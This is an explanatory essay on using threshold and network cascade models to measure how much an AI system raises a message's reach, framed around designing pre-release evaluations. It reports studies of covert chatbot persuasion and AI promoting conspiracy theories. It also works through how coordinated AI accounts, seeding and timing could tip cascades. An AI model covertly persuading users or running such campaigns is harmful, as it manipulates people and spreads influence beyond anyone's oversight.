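# Threshold models of social contagion as a test of how far AI can spread a message

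## What reach is, and what a test of an AI's effect on it must compare

A threshold model of social contagion is a simulation in which each person takes up a behaviour or passes on a message once enough of the people around them have done so. Sociologists have used these models since the 1970s to study riots, strikes and the spread of new habits, and researchers now use them to study how posts travel online. A newer question is whether the models can measure how much an AI system adds to a message's audience.

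Suppose a town's blood bank wants more donors. Its press officer writes an 80-word post asking people to book an appointment, and a language model writes another of the same length from the same facts. The press officer's post reaches 2,000 people and the model's reaches 3,000. Whether the model's writing explains the extra 1,000 depends on what else differed between the two, such as who posted first, at what hour, and from how many accounts.

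The *reach* of the post is the number or proportion of people it gets to. Some studies count everyone who saw a message, and others count only those who shared it or did what it asked. These counts can differ widely, so a figure for reach means little unless we know what it counts. The people who post before anyone has reacted are the *seeds*. Everyone in the simulation belongs to a network, and a person's *degree* is the number of neighbours they have in it. If Ana, who lives in the town, has ten neighbours, her degree is ten. Her *threshold* is the number or proportion of others who must act before she does. If it is three, she shares the post once three of her neighbours have shared it. Her sharing it may bring another neighbour to their threshold, and a chain of people prompting each other in this way is a *cascade*.

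In the simplest models Ana is a *deterministic node*, which means she always shares a post when three or more friends have shared it and never when only two have. A real person in Ana's place might share one post after a single friend has and ignore another that six friends have shared. Much of the doubt about using threshold models to measure an AI's effect comes from this difference between the models and real behavior.

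### Persuasion and reach

Most of what researchers know about AI and influence concerns persuasion, or changing the mind of someone who is already reading. Reach is how many people read, share or adopt a message. Ana might read the post, resolve to give blood and tell nobody, or she might send it to all ten neighbours because she finds the wording ridiculous. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) uses the political scientist John Zaller's distinction between receiving a message and accepting it, where a person has to receive it first. For the message to spread, someone who receives it must also pass it on.

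The evidence is strongest for acceptance. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI or a human trying to persuade them, and rated the proposal again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The human persuaders included ordinary crowd workers, the winners of a persuasion tournament, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had picked the issues themselves and spent about eight paid hours preparing. AI moved opinion 8.2 points further than the crowd workers did, 5.6 points further than the tournament winners and 4.6 points further than the debaters. In a later experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save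 the Children. Compared with the control group, they gave an average of 21 pence more after talking to the AI and about 7 pence more after talking to professional fundraisers.

These effects are large, but they fade. Among participants whom the team reached again five to ten months later, AI's effect on attitudes had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. The experiments also did not measure spread. The researchers paid every participant to join the chat, so delivery was certain, and they did not count what anyone later passed on. There is also some reason to doubt that the AI's advantage would carry over to a post. The AI wrote 294 words per reply on average, and the debaters wrote 54. When the team held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over debaters who had since had extra coaching disappeared. A post that people share is usually closer to those shorter replies than to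 a fourteen-minute conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues also caution that persuasive capability "does not imply limitless reach", and note that exposure varies far more between pieces of digital content than persuasiveness does.

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports an experiment on whether a chatbot changes people's views when they don't have to discuss the subject with it. The researchers built their own chatbot service, let people get used to it for four weeks, and then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot had instructions to argue covertly against the user's view of universal basic income whenever the conversation gave a natural opening. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of these finished with a single, openly persuasive conversation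 on the subject. The eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. On a question about paying everyone $1,500 a month, these effects come to about 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

In the group given the quiet message, the chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and after five weeks just a third of the group had come across the message. The team then added an economics story to every user's daily digest and put suggested economic topics on the home page. By the end, 60% had come across the message at least once. That figure measures reach in the narrowest sense, a count of people the message got to. It doesn't measure spread, because each user talked alone with a chatbot and the researchers did not follow the argument from one person to the next. Users whose earlier chats had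 suggested many openings for the message received more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those with few, but their views shifted no more.

A persuasion score may not predict sharing well enough to be converted into a lower threshold for the simulation. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory with a language model that argued either for or against it. Both kinds of conversation shifted average belief substantially. When participants wrote mock social media posts, however, the debunking conversations had a large effect on the posts and the promoting ones had little. Thresholds set from the belief scores alone would therefore predict that the promotion spreads much further than the posts suggest. Because the posts were mock-ups that nobody received, the study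 did not measure reach itself.

### The uplift ratio

*Reach uplift* puts the AI's contribution into one number:

U = E[reach with AI] / E[reach with comparison]

E stands for expected value, which in a simulation is the average over many runs of the same set-up. A U of 1 means that the AI made no difference to average reach, and a U of 1.5 means that average reach was 50% higher with the AI. The blood bank's 3,000 against 2,000 would give a U of 1.5, provided that both figures are averages rather than single results.

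Reach must be averaged over many runs because most cascades stay small and a few spread very far. Suppose that in 100 runs the press officer's post reaches 20 people in 95 of them and 4,000 in the other five, for an expected reach of 219. Suppose the model's post reaches 20 people in 90 runs and 4,000 in ten, for an expected reach of 418. U is then about 1.9, yet both posts reach 20 people in a typical run, and a tester who ran each once would see that result for both about 86 times in 100. A careful tester also reports both averages beside U, because the ratio doesn't show scale: going from two readers to four gives a U of 2.

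The denominator of the fraction comes from a *matched baseline*, a run identical to the test run except that the tester has removed or replaced the AI's contribution. The network, the seeds and everyone's thresholds stay the same. What replaces the AI's contribution depends on the question. If the baseline uses the press officer's post, U compares the model with a professional, and if it uses an older model's post, U measures progress between models. If nothing replaces the AI's post, U mostly measures the value of posting something. Stanford GSB's *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* describes one experiment in which people were more willing to share counterarguments when they thought an AI had written them. If only one version carries an AI label, the result therefore includes the label's effect.

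### Three routes to a larger audience

Ana, whose threshold is three, has seen two neighbours share the blood bank's post, so she hasn't shared it herself. An AI could lower her threshold by writing the post so well that two shares are enough. It could instead run an extra account among her neighbours, so that she sees a third share. Or, if a third neighbour had already shared the post at four in the morning and Ana missed it, better timing or better targeting of people likely to be looking would make sure she sees that third share.

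Ana shares in every one of these cases, and the count of reach rises by the same amount, so nobody could tell from the count which case had happened. Yet the cases support very different claims about AI. Better wording depends on how the model writes, but a spammer with a simple script can also supply extra accounts, and timing depends heavily on the platform. If an AI campaign with 500 accounts reaches more people than a press officer with one, the result shows little about the AI's prose.

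So a test has to vary one route at a time. To measure the effect of wording, the tester changes the text and keeps the seeds, accounts and timing fixed. To measure seeding, the tester keeps the text and adds accounts. To measure exposure, the tester changes only who sees the post and when. Velez and colleagues came close to a real-world test of exposure when they changed their platform's digest and home page but kept the chatbot's instructions the same. The share of users who had encountered the message almost doubled. Every user got the new features at once, so the comparison is only between before and after, which is weaker than a randomised one. Simulated campaigns, in which language models run accounts on an artificial platform, can easily change wording, seeding and exposure together.

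Thresholds make the routes interact, so testing each change alone can miss an effect. Suppose only one of Ana's neighbours has shared the post, and her threshold is three. Better wording that lowers her threshold to two would not make her act, and neither would one extra account sharing the post. Together they would, because she would see two shares and need only two. A tester who added up the separate effects would predict zero. Combined runs are therefore worth doing, but only alongside single-change runs for comparison.

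The simplest threshold models also assume that Ana sees everything her neighbours do. They therefore leave out the exposure route, which is a weakness when a platform's algorithm picks the posts she sees.

### Who wants the measurement

Velez and colleagues want future evaluations to measure how often persuasive content reaches users in ordinary use, as well as how well it persuades them. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, contrasts the strong experimental results with what he sees as an absence of evidence for AI persuasion in the wild. A good measure of reach would help show whether this mismatch arises because persuasive content seldom reaches people.

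AI developers and regulators also have reasons to care about reach, though they mostly write about manipulation. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which bypasses that process by deceiving them. Large-scale manipulation does harm by spreading, but neither OpenAI nor Google has published a provision that measures spread.

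OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which it uses to judge whether a model is too dangerous to release, once had a persuasion category. The critical level, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, was content strong enough to "convince almost anyone to take action" on a belief. That standard concerns the content's effect on each person, regardless of how many people it reaches. The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), tracks three areas of capability, none of which is persuasion. OpenAI explained in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that it would handle persuasion by other means, such as limiting political campaigning with its tools and investigating misuse. In August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework, mainly because of events in cybersecurity, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*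 (2026).

Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) still includes harmful manipulation among the kinds of misuse for which it defines a critical capability level, the point at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless Google adds safeguards. When Google introduced the category in 2025, it described models that someone could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes settings, as reported in Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). The phrase could cover a whole population, but Google DeepMind (2026) tests individuals, whose reactions do not affect one another. It recruits participants, records their attitudes, assigns them at random to an AI or to a baseline without one, and then measures their attitudes and behaviour.

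The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks that its signatories undertake to assess, but it does not prescribe a measure of spread. The *Frontier Governance Framework* is the public summary that OpenAI, a signatory, produced under the Code. Its definition of harmful manipulation includes influence operations, election interference and coordinated campaigns, all of which depend on reaching many people. OpenAI sets out three tiers of capability each for cyber attacks, weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation, where it calls its approach exploratory. It believes that monitoring after release may suit manipulation risks better than testing the model beforehand.

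That position is partly right, because how far a message travels depends on accounts, followers and feeds, none of which is part of the AI model. But monitoring can only find a campaign that has already begun. A test before release needs a stand-in for the audience, and the simplest is a threshold model of a crowd.

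## Granovetter's crowd of 100

The standard threshold model of a crowd comes from sociology. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) wanted to explain how groups of people with nearly the same preferences can behave in completely different ways. Everyone in his model has two options, such as joining a riot or staying out of it, and the appeal of each depends on how many others have chosen it. For example, a rioter is less likely to be arrested in a large crowd than alone. A person's threshold is the number of others who must join before the benefits of joining outweigh the costs for that person. Someone with a threshold of 0, whom Granovetter calls an instigator, will riot even if nobody else does.

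Granovetter mainly uses riots to illustrate his model, but he also suggests strikes, migration and walking out of a boring lecture. His example closest to a social media post is a rumour, which some people will repeat after hearing it once and others only after hearing it from several people.

### Where the crowd stops

Let r(t) be the share of the crowd that is active at step t, and let F(x) be the share of people whose thresholds are x or lower. The people active at the next step are exactly those whose thresholds the current share has met, so

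r(t+1) = F(r(t))

If 60% of the crowd is active now, the share active at the next step is the share with thresholds of 60% or less. Repeating this calculation eventually gives the same number twice in a row, and the crowd stops there. At this resting point, F(r) = r, where F(r) is the share of people with thresholds of r or less. On a graph, it is where the curve of F meets the diagonal line of equal values. A crowd can have several resting points, and if it starts with nobody active, it stops at the lowest one.

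Granovetter's best-known example applies the rule to 100 people in a square, one with each threshold from 0 to 99. The instigator, whose threshold is 0, breaks a window. The person with threshold 1 then joins, and with two people now rioting, so does the person with threshold 2. This continues until all 100 have joined.

He then swaps the person with threshold 1 for a second person with threshold 2, so that the thresholds run 0, 2, 2, 3 and so on up to 99. The instigator still breaks a window, but everyone else is waiting for at least two people to act, so the riot ends with one rioter. The average threshold rises from 49.50 to 49.51.

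Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, state the general condition for everyone to join. At every level of activity L, from 0 to one less than the size of the group, more than L people must have thresholds of L or lower. The second crowd fails at L = 1 because only the instigator has a threshold of 1 or lower. They also describe a group in which every member has a threshold of 1. All of its members are keen to act, but none ever does because nobody has a threshold of 0.

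### One message, two crowds

Suppose the people in these crowds are deciding whether to share the blood bank's post, and reach is the number who share it. The press officer's wording leaves every threshold unchanged, but the language model's wording appeals slightly more to one person, whose threshold falls from 2 to 1.

In the second crowd, this person fills the gap, so reach goes from 1 to 100 and the uplift U is 100. In the first crowd, the thresholds become 0, 1, 1, 3, 4 and so on. The person with threshold 3 still shares the post because three people have already shared it, and the chain continues. Reach is 100 with either wording, so U is 1. Both crowds see the same two posts, and the model has the same effect on the one reader it influences in each.

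A more persuasive post can reach fewer people. Suppose another version lowers the thresholds of 97 people in the second crowd by one each, everyone except the instigator and the two people with threshold 2. The crowd still has nobody with a threshold of 1, so reach stays at 1. Although this version influences 97 times as many people as the first, by the same amount each, its U is 1 instead of 100.

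If one extra account shared the post at the start, all 100 people in the second crowd would also share it, because the two people with threshold 2 would then see two shares.

Both crowds are contrived, and a tester who averages over many crowds will get less extreme results. Granovetter imagines drawing crowds of 100 at random from a large population in which every threshold from 0 to 99 is equally common. About 37% of these crowds contain no instigator, and another 14% contain one instigator but nobody with threshold 1. So in just over half of the crowds, at most one person riots.

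*Large Deviations and Critical Scaling in the Finite-Population Granovetter Threshold Model* (Fontanari, 2026) calculates what happens if each crowd has exactly one guaranteed instigator and the other thresholds are random. In a crowd of N people, the average share who end up active is roughly √(π/2N), which comes to about 12 people in 100. The chance that all 100 join is 1 in 100. *Exact Solution of Granovetter's Threshold Model for a Finite Population* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2026) extends the calculation to crowds with several instigators. Its formula implies that replacing one of the other 99 people with a second instigator raises the average to about 23. That one person multiplies the average by about 1.9, an uplift far from both 1 (no effect) and 100.

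### A small change in spread

Granovetter's second example produces similar results without the artificial row of evenly spaced thresholds. It uses a bell curve, with most people's thresholds near the average and fewer towards the extremes. He fixes the average threshold at 25 in a crowd of 100 and varies only the standard deviation, a measure of spread. As the standard deviation increases from zero, the final number of rioters rises slowly to about six. At a standard deviation of about 12.2, it jumps to nearly 100. It then declines slowly towards 50, because when the spread is very large, about half the people will act unprompted and the other half never will.

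Under this rule, the crowd stops at about 4 people when the standard deviation of thresholds is 12, but practically everyone joins when it is 12.5. A message could cause that change by making willing people slightly more willing and reluctant people slightly more reluctant. A threshold of 13 would fall to 12.5 and one of 37 would rise to 37.5, leaving the average at 25. If thresholds tracked opinions, an experiment that compared average opinion, as those of Hackenburg and colleagues did, would find no effect, even though the message's uplift in this crowd would be about 25.

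The jump happens because of how the curve meets the diagonal. At a standard deviation of 12, they meet at about 4, 9 and 100 people. The middle point is a tipping point, because a crowd that gets past it will keep growing to nearly 100. As the standard deviation increases, the two lower meeting points move together and then disappear, so the crowd grows to nearly 100 without stopping.

A temporary push can therefore have a lasting effect. Granovetter and Soong (1986), in *Threshold Models of Interpersonal Effects in Consumer Demand*, apply the same rule to shoppers who are more likely to buy a product when others have bought it. A seller could cut the price just long enough to carry sales past the tipping point, then raise it again and keep the new customers. A short burst of activity by AI accounts could work the same way, so a tester should keep measuring the message's spread after the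 accounts stop posting.

Seeding can produce a jump too. In one of Ishikawa and Fontanari's examples, thresholds cluster around 50% and some people are active from the start. Raising the starting share from 5% to 7% raises the final share from about 6% to about 9%, an uplift of roughly 1.5. Raising the starting share from 10% to 12% raises the final share from about 17% to 100%, an uplift of about 6. The jump occurs when the starting share passes one-ninth of the population.

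These calculations treat the distribution of thresholds as a smooth curve, but the thresholds in an actual group of 100 people only approximate it. Macy and Evtushenko drew 100 groups of 100 from Granovetter's bell curve at its critical point, with an average threshold of 25 and a standard deviation of 12.2. The cascade reached nearly everyone in a quarter of the groups and failed in the rest. A tester who tried a post on one such group could easily see it spread or fail for reasons unrelated to the post.

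### Reading persuasiveness from reach

Granovetter concludes that "it is hazardous to infer individual dispositions from aggregate outcomes". He imagines newspapers describing his first crowd as a mob of radicals and his second as a lone troublemaker surrounded by solid citizens, although 99 of the 100 people are the same in both.

Concluding that an AI writes persuasively because its post spread widely repeats the newspapers' mistake. The post may have moved only one reader, who happened to be at a gap in the crowd's thresholds, or nobody, if the crowd was ready to share almost anything. A post that fails to spread may still have impressed many readers whose thresholds remained too high for them to share it.

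People who share a message don't necessarily approve of it. A threshold describes what a person does, whatever they think of it. Granovetter illustrates this with the sociologist David Matza's interviews with delinquent boys. Most of the boys did not think stealing was right or particularly want to do it, but none could admit this without losing status. They therefore had low thresholds for joining in, and anyone who judged their values by their behaviour would have been wrong.

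The hazard depends on the distribution of thresholds. Some distributions have very stable resting points, which small changes to the crowd barely affect. A tester can check for this stability by altering a few thresholds at random and running the simulation again. If U swings between 1 and 100, it mostly reflects the makeup of the crowd. In a simulation, the tester can also report how far the message moved each threshold, separately from the resulting reach, but on a real platform the thresholds are unknown.

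Granovetter reports a test by David Dozier, who estimated thresholds from records of when women in 23 Korean villages first adopted family planning. Dozier took each woman's threshold from her place in the order of adoption, worked out in 18 villages which personal characteristics went with high or low thresholds, and used the results to predict adoption in the other five. When the characteristics explained less than half of the variation in thresholds, the threshold model predicted worse than standard methods. When they explained more than half, it did far better, and many of its predictions were almost perfect. Granovetter is cautious about this success because some of the characteristics could not have been measured before the women made their decisions.

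Even good estimates would apply only to the case they came from. Granovetter says that a person's threshold isn't fixed from one riot to the next, because the costs and benefits differ. Knowing that Ana's threshold is three for the blood bank's post would be little help in predicting what she would do with a post about parking charges.

### What the model leaves out

Everyone in this model behaves deterministically. Granovetter and Soong defended this simplification in *Threshold Models of Diffusion and Collective Behavior* (1983). They call models that include chance "notoriously intractable" and argue that "deterministic models ought not to be given up until absolutely necessary" (quoted in Macy and Evtushenko). They add that chance is unnecessary because threshold models already account for differences between people.

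The first argument is weaker now because a computer can simulate a crowd with random behaviour thousands of times, so nobody needs to solve the equations by hand. The second argument accounts for the difference between Ana and her neighbour, but not for Ana sharing a post on Tuesday that she would have ignored on Wednesday. This variation matters a good deal in a crowd with a gap in its thresholds, because one person who acts early by accident can restart a stalled cascade.

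No one in the 1978 model loses interest when a post becomes too popular. Granovetter and Soong later gave each person a second, higher threshold at which they stop, like a diner who avoids both empty restaurants and packed ones. With both thresholds, the number of active people may rise and fall forever, in which case a measurement of reach depends on when it is taken.

Everyone in the model also knows exactly how many others have acted. Granovetter discusses several ways this assumption can fail. People may misjudge the size of a crowd, or those who have acted may keep quiet about it, so others never learn that their thresholds have been met. He also points out that a large riot is rarely a single crowd. The 1965 riot in Watts, Los Angeles, consisted of more than 1,850 separate incidents over five days, and no rioter could have kept count of them all.

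The last simplification is that everyone has equal influence. Granovetter gives the example of a man with a threshold of 50% in a crowd of 100, of whom 48 are rioting. If everyone influences him equally, he should stay out. But suppose 20 of these people are his friends, 15 of those friends are rioting, and each friend influences him twice as much as a stranger does. He then responds as if 63 out of 120 people, or 52.5%, were rioting, and he joins.

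Granovetter's team ran simulations that added random friendships like these to both of his crowds of 100. The second crowd hardly changed and rarely got beyond five to ten rioters. Without friendships, the first crowd always ends with all 100 rioting, but for most of the combinations of friendship and influence that the team tried, its most common result was a single rioter.

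## Watts's random network and the cascade window

Granovetter added friendships to a crowd in which everyone could already see everyone else. *A simple model of global cascades on random networks* (Watts, 2002) instead assumes that people see only their friends. Watts, a sociologist, wanted to explain why some books and films with small marketing budgets become hits when many others that looked just as promising do not, and how a system can absorb many small shocks and then collapse after one no bigger than the rest.

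Each person in Watts's model watches only their neighbours, and their threshold is a fraction of them. Ana's threshold of three neighbours out of ten becomes 0.3. With twenty neighbours and the same threshold, she would wait for six. Watts thinks fractions suit decisions better than counts, because the more signals a person receives, the less each one matters.

In the simplest form of Watts's random network, every pair of people has the same small chance of being neighbours, so most people have close to the average number of neighbours, z. One person chosen at random acts first, and anyone who acts stays active. Most cascades are local and stop within a step or two. A *global cascade* reaches a large share of the network, however large the network is.

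### The cascade condition

Suppose one person in a network of a million shares the blood bank's post. At first, almost everyone who sees it has only one neighbour who shared it, because in a large, sparse random network two friends of the same person rarely have another friend in common. So the post can spread only through people who will share it when only one neighbour has. Watts calls these people *vulnerable* and everyone else *stable*.

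Whether a chain of vulnerable people keeps growing depends on three quantities:

1. The chance that a person with k neighbours is vulnerable. One neighbour is 1/k of the total, so the person's threshold must be 1/k or lower. The share of people with such thresholds is F(1/k), where F is the same function as in Granovetter's model.
2. The chance that a link leads to someone with k neighbours. A person with eight neighbours sits at the end of eight links and a person with two at the end of only two, so links lead disproportionately to well-connected people. If p_k is the share of people with k neighbours, the chance is k·p_k/z.
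3. The number of new people this person can pass the post to. It is k − 1, because one of the k neighbours is the person the post came from.

Multiplying these together and adding up over every possible k gives the *branching number*:

B = (1/z) Σ k(k−1) p_k F(1/k)

B is the average number of vulnerable people whom each newly active vulnerable person activates. If B is below 1, each round of sharing tends to be smaller than the last, and the chain dies out. If B is above 1, the chain can keep growing, and a single seed can set off a global cascade. Watts reached the same condition by finding when the average size of a cluster of linked vulnerable people becomes infinite.

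A branching number above 1 shows only that a global cascade is possible. It doesn't give the chance that a particular seed will succeed or the size of the resulting cascade, as *Interplay Between Network Heterogeneity and Activation Thresholds in Global Cascades* (Meador-Woodruff and Ghoshal, 2026) points out. Watts examined both in simulations of 10,000 people. The frequency of global cascades closely matched the share of people who either belonged to the largest vulnerable cluster or had a neighbour in it. The average size of those cascades matched the size of the largest connected part of the whole network, which Watts found surprising. His explanation, which he offered only as plausible, is that once the vulnerable people have acted, the stable people around them each have several active neighbours, and nearly all of them act too. If it holds, a better-written post makes a global cascade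 more likely but hardly any larger.

### The two edges of the window

As people gain neighbours, each can pass a post to more people but becomes harder for one neighbour to persuade. B therefore tends to rise and then fall as the average degree increases. The *cascade window* is the range of average degrees for which B exceeds 1.

The lower edge of the cascade window is near an average degree of 1. Almost everyone there is vulnerable because they have only one or two neighbours, so a single neighbour makes up at least half of the total. But the network is fragmented, and a post soon runs out of people to reach. Cascade sizes at this edge follow a power law, which means that there is no typical size and larger cascades are steadily rarer. In Watts's simulations, cascades ten times as large were about 32 times as rare.

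At the high edge, people have plenty of links, but most have too many neighbours for one to make a difference, so nearly every post stops spreading at once. A thin cluster of vulnerable people still runs through the network, however, and in the rare cases when a seed touches it, the dense links carry the post to almost everyone. Watts ran 1,000 trials in networks of 1,000 people with an average degree of 6.14. One cascade reached the whole network and the others stayed small. A tester who ran a post 100 times under these conditions would have about a 90% chance of seeing only small cascades and concluding that the audience was immune.

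### A threshold cut that does nothing

In a simple random network, degrees follow a Poisson distribution, which describes counts that cluster around an average. If everyone also has the same threshold, a person is vulnerable when they have K neighbours or fewer, where K is the largest whole number not above 1/threshold. The branching number then reduces to

B = z · P(Poisson(z) ≤ K − 2)

where P is the chance that a Poisson count with average z comes out at K − 2 or less.

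With a threshold of 0.18, K is 5, and B is above 1 when the average degree is between about 1.02 and 5.76. B peaks at about 1.9 when the average degree is three. With any shared threshold above 0.25, K is at most 3 and B never exceeds 0.84, so there is no cascade window.

Suppose that people in the blood bank's town have 6.5 neighbours on average and that the press officer's post gives everyone a threshold of 0.20. A language model's version lowers the threshold to 0.17, but K is still 5 and B is still 0.73, so it has no advantage. A third version lowers the threshold to 0.16, which raises K to 6 and B to 1.45 and puts the town inside the cascade window.

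Cutting the threshold from 0.20 to 0.17 makes no more people vulnerable, but the smaller cut from 0.17 to 0.16 does, because neighbours come in whole numbers. For a person with six neighbours, one neighbour is 0.167 of the total. At a threshold of 0.17, this person shares only after two neighbours have, but at 0.16 one is enough.

The same theory gives each post's average reach from one random seed. At a threshold of 0.20 or 0.17, the average is about six people, including the seed, whatever the town's size. At 0.16, there is about a 78% chance of a global cascade that reaches nearly everyone. The uplift U of the third version over the press officer's is about 1,200 in a town of 10,000 and about 12,000 in a town of 100,000. Once a message makes global cascades possible, U depends mostly on the size of the simulated population, so anyone comparing uplifts from two simulations needs to know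 how many people were in each.

These figures treat the network as infinitely large. Whitney, in *Exploring Watts' Cascade Boundary*, ran thousands of trials on networks of 2,000 to 36,000 people and found rare cascades through the whole network above the theoretical high edge. When K is 5, they occur up to an average degree of about 6.5, the same as in the example. These cascades begin when a seed activates a few vulnerable people, two of whom share a stable neighbour. With two active neighbours, that person acts too and may carry the cascade into another vulnerable cluster.

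Whitney saw about one such cascade in several hundred tries near this boundary. If the press officer's post reached everyone in the town of 10,000 once in 300 runs, its average reach would rise from about 6 to about 40, and U would fall from 1,200 to about 200. A tester who ran the baseline only 100 times would probably see no such cascade and report U as 1,200.

Whitney also found large differences between networks that looked almost identical. Most networks of 9,000 people with average degrees of about 11.5 produced between 0 and 15 whole-network cascades in 2,000 trials. One produced 188, apparently because it contained an unusually large vulnerable cluster. If a tester ran the AI's post on that network and the press officer's on a typical one, the AI would appear to multiply the number of large cascades at least twelvefold, even if the posts were identical. A matched baseline rules out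 this error, but only runs on many networks can show whether a result is typical.

### When thresholds vary

Watts also replaced the shared threshold with thresholds drawn from bell curves with standard deviations of 0.05 and 0.1, and the cascade window widened. Varying the thresholds also removes the steps from the example. The table applies the smaller standard deviation to the town with an average degree of 6.5, ignoring the very few people whose thresholds would fall below zero.

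| Average threshold | B if everyone has this threshold | B if thresholds vary around it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.73 | 0.91 |
| 0.17 | 0.73 | 1.64 |
| 0.16 | 1.45 | 1.95 |

The results for the two posts are now reversed. Going from 0.20 to 0.17, which did nothing before, opens the cascade window, while going from 0.17 to 0.16, which was decisive before, only moves B further above 1. A tester who gives everyone the same threshold for convenience may therefore end up measuring a rounding effect.

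Variation in the number of neighbours has the opposite effect. When Watts kept one shared threshold but gave a few people very many neighbours and most people few, the window narrowed. His explanation is that someone who is vulnerable because of a low threshold can still have many neighbours to pass a post to, whereas someone who is vulnerable because they have only two neighbours can pass it to just one more.

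Meador-Woodruff and Ghoshal put the two kinds of variation together and asked what happens as everyone gains connections. The answer turns on how many people have thresholds very close to zero. The researchers describe this supply with an exponent, α: for small x, the share of people with thresholds below x is roughly proportional to x^α. An α below 1 means that thresholds pile up near zero, and an α above 1 means that they thin out to nothing. In a well-connected random network,

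B is roughly proportional to z^(1−α)

Doubling everyone's connections roughly doubles the number of people each person can pass a post to, and divides the chance that a person is vulnerable by 2^α. B therefore rises by about 40% if α is 0.5 and halves if α is 2. So more connections help a post spread when very low thresholds are common, but eventually stop it when they are rare. If such thresholds are rare enough, only people with few neighbours remain vulnerable, and B falls at a rate that depends on how quickly these people disappear from the network as connections increase.

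When α is exactly 1, the two effects cancel and B settles at a constant, whatever the shape of the network. If thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 0.4, for instance, the constant is 2.5, and the window never closes, however many friends people have. If thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1, much as in Granovetter's first crowd, B stays just below 1.

This result also qualifies Watts's finding about mixed thresholds. For a bell curve, the constant is the curve's height at a threshold of zero, so the curve's width matters only because it changes how many people have thresholds near zero. With an average threshold of 0.18, the constant is about 0.01 for a standard deviation of 0.05 and about 0.8 for a standard deviation of 0.1. Both values are below 1, so the variation moves the high edge of the window outwards but does not remove it.

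As with Granovetter's bell curve, a message could greatly change reach while barely moving the average threshold. Here the thresholds that matter are those near zero, which a tester can estimate least precisely because a modest sample contains few people who have them. The theory is also limited by its assumption that a person's threshold is unrelated to how many neighbours they have. Meador-Woodruff and Ghoshal say that recommendation algorithms could change the pattern of connections, but that their analysis cannot show what any particular intervention would do.

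### Who should post first

It seems obvious that a campaign should start with the best-connected people. In Watts's model, the chance that a seed with k neighbours sets off a global cascade is about

1 − (1 − S)^k

where S is the share of the population in the largest vulnerable cluster. In the middle of the window S is large, and almost any seed with a few neighbours will do. Near either edge S is small and the chance is close to k·S, so a seed with twice as many neighbours is twice as likely to succeed.

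The best-connected person's advantage over an average one is then roughly the ratio of their degrees. In a simple random network of 10,000 people, this ratio is about 7 at the low edge of the cascade window and about 3 at the high edge. It is much greater in networks with a few enormous hubs. Watts concludes that highly connected people are critical triggers when the network is sparse, but that near the high edge most cascades start with people who have an average number of connections, because there are so many more of them. Campaigners who can choose where to start would still prefer the best-connected person.

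Watts and Dodds (2007), in *Influentials, Networks, and Public Opinion Formation*, tested the popular theory that a minority of influential people shapes everyone else's opinions. They defined influentials as the 10% of people with the most direct influence and compared cascades started by influentials with cascades started by average people. Under most conditions they tried, influentials were only modestly more important than average people, and a critical mass of easily influenced people drove the large cascades. Ormerod and Evans (2011), in *Ex ante prediction of cascade sizes on networks of agents*, reached a similar view when they tried to predict the size of simulated cascades in advance. Their regressions explained on average only 32% of the variation in random networks and 46% in networks with large hubs.

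Hubs matter more when a campaign can use many of them at once. Singh, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2013), in *Threshold-limited spreading in social networks with multiple initiators*, seeded 1% of a random network of 1,000 people, each with a threshold of 0.18. Seeding the people with the most neighbours gave the widest cascade window and the fastest spread, while seeding people at random gave the narrowest window. Hubs can influence many people and are also the hardest to win over, so starting with them removes the main obstacles to spread.

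Starting a message with highly connected people may not be enough to spread it from one community to another. *Degree-targeted cascades in modular, degree-heterogeneous networks* (2020) reports simulations of networks made up of separate groups. Starting with highly connected people reduced the number of seeds needed for a cascade. But the cascade could cross into another group only if there were enough links between the groups, and the choice of seeds did not change how many links were needed.

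### Larger seeds

The branching number assumes a seed so small that nobody has two of its members as neighbours. A campaign with hundreds of accounts can break this assumption, and people who need two or three active neighbours can then become active from the outset. Gleeson and Cahalane (2007), in *Seed size strongly affects cascades on random networks*, calculated the average cascade size for a seed of any size.

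Let s be the share of people who are active at the start, and let q be the chance that a given neighbour of someone who has not yet acted is active. At each step,

q(next) = s + (1 − s) Σ (k/z) p_k Σ C(k−1, m) q^m (1−q)^(k−1−m) F(m/k)

The neighbour is a seed with probability s. If not, the neighbour can still be activated by their k − 1 neighbours other than the person in question. The inner sum runs over m, the number of these who are active, and F(m/k) is the chance that m are enough to activate the neighbour. C(k−1, m) counts the ways of choosing which m are active. As in Granovetter's model, one repeats the calculation until the answer stops changing.

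In the town with an average degree of 6.5, these equations give a critical seed of about 13 people per 10,000 when everyone's threshold is 0.17. Cascades stay small below that number and spread to nearly everyone above it. At a threshold of 0.20, the critical seed is about 16. So cutting the threshold from 0.20 to 0.17, which did not help a post with one seed, would let a post with 14 or 15 seeds per 10,000 people spread to nearly everyone instead of staying small. In a town of only 10,000, the change from small to large cascades would be less abrupt, because the outcome would also depend on which people happened to be seeds.

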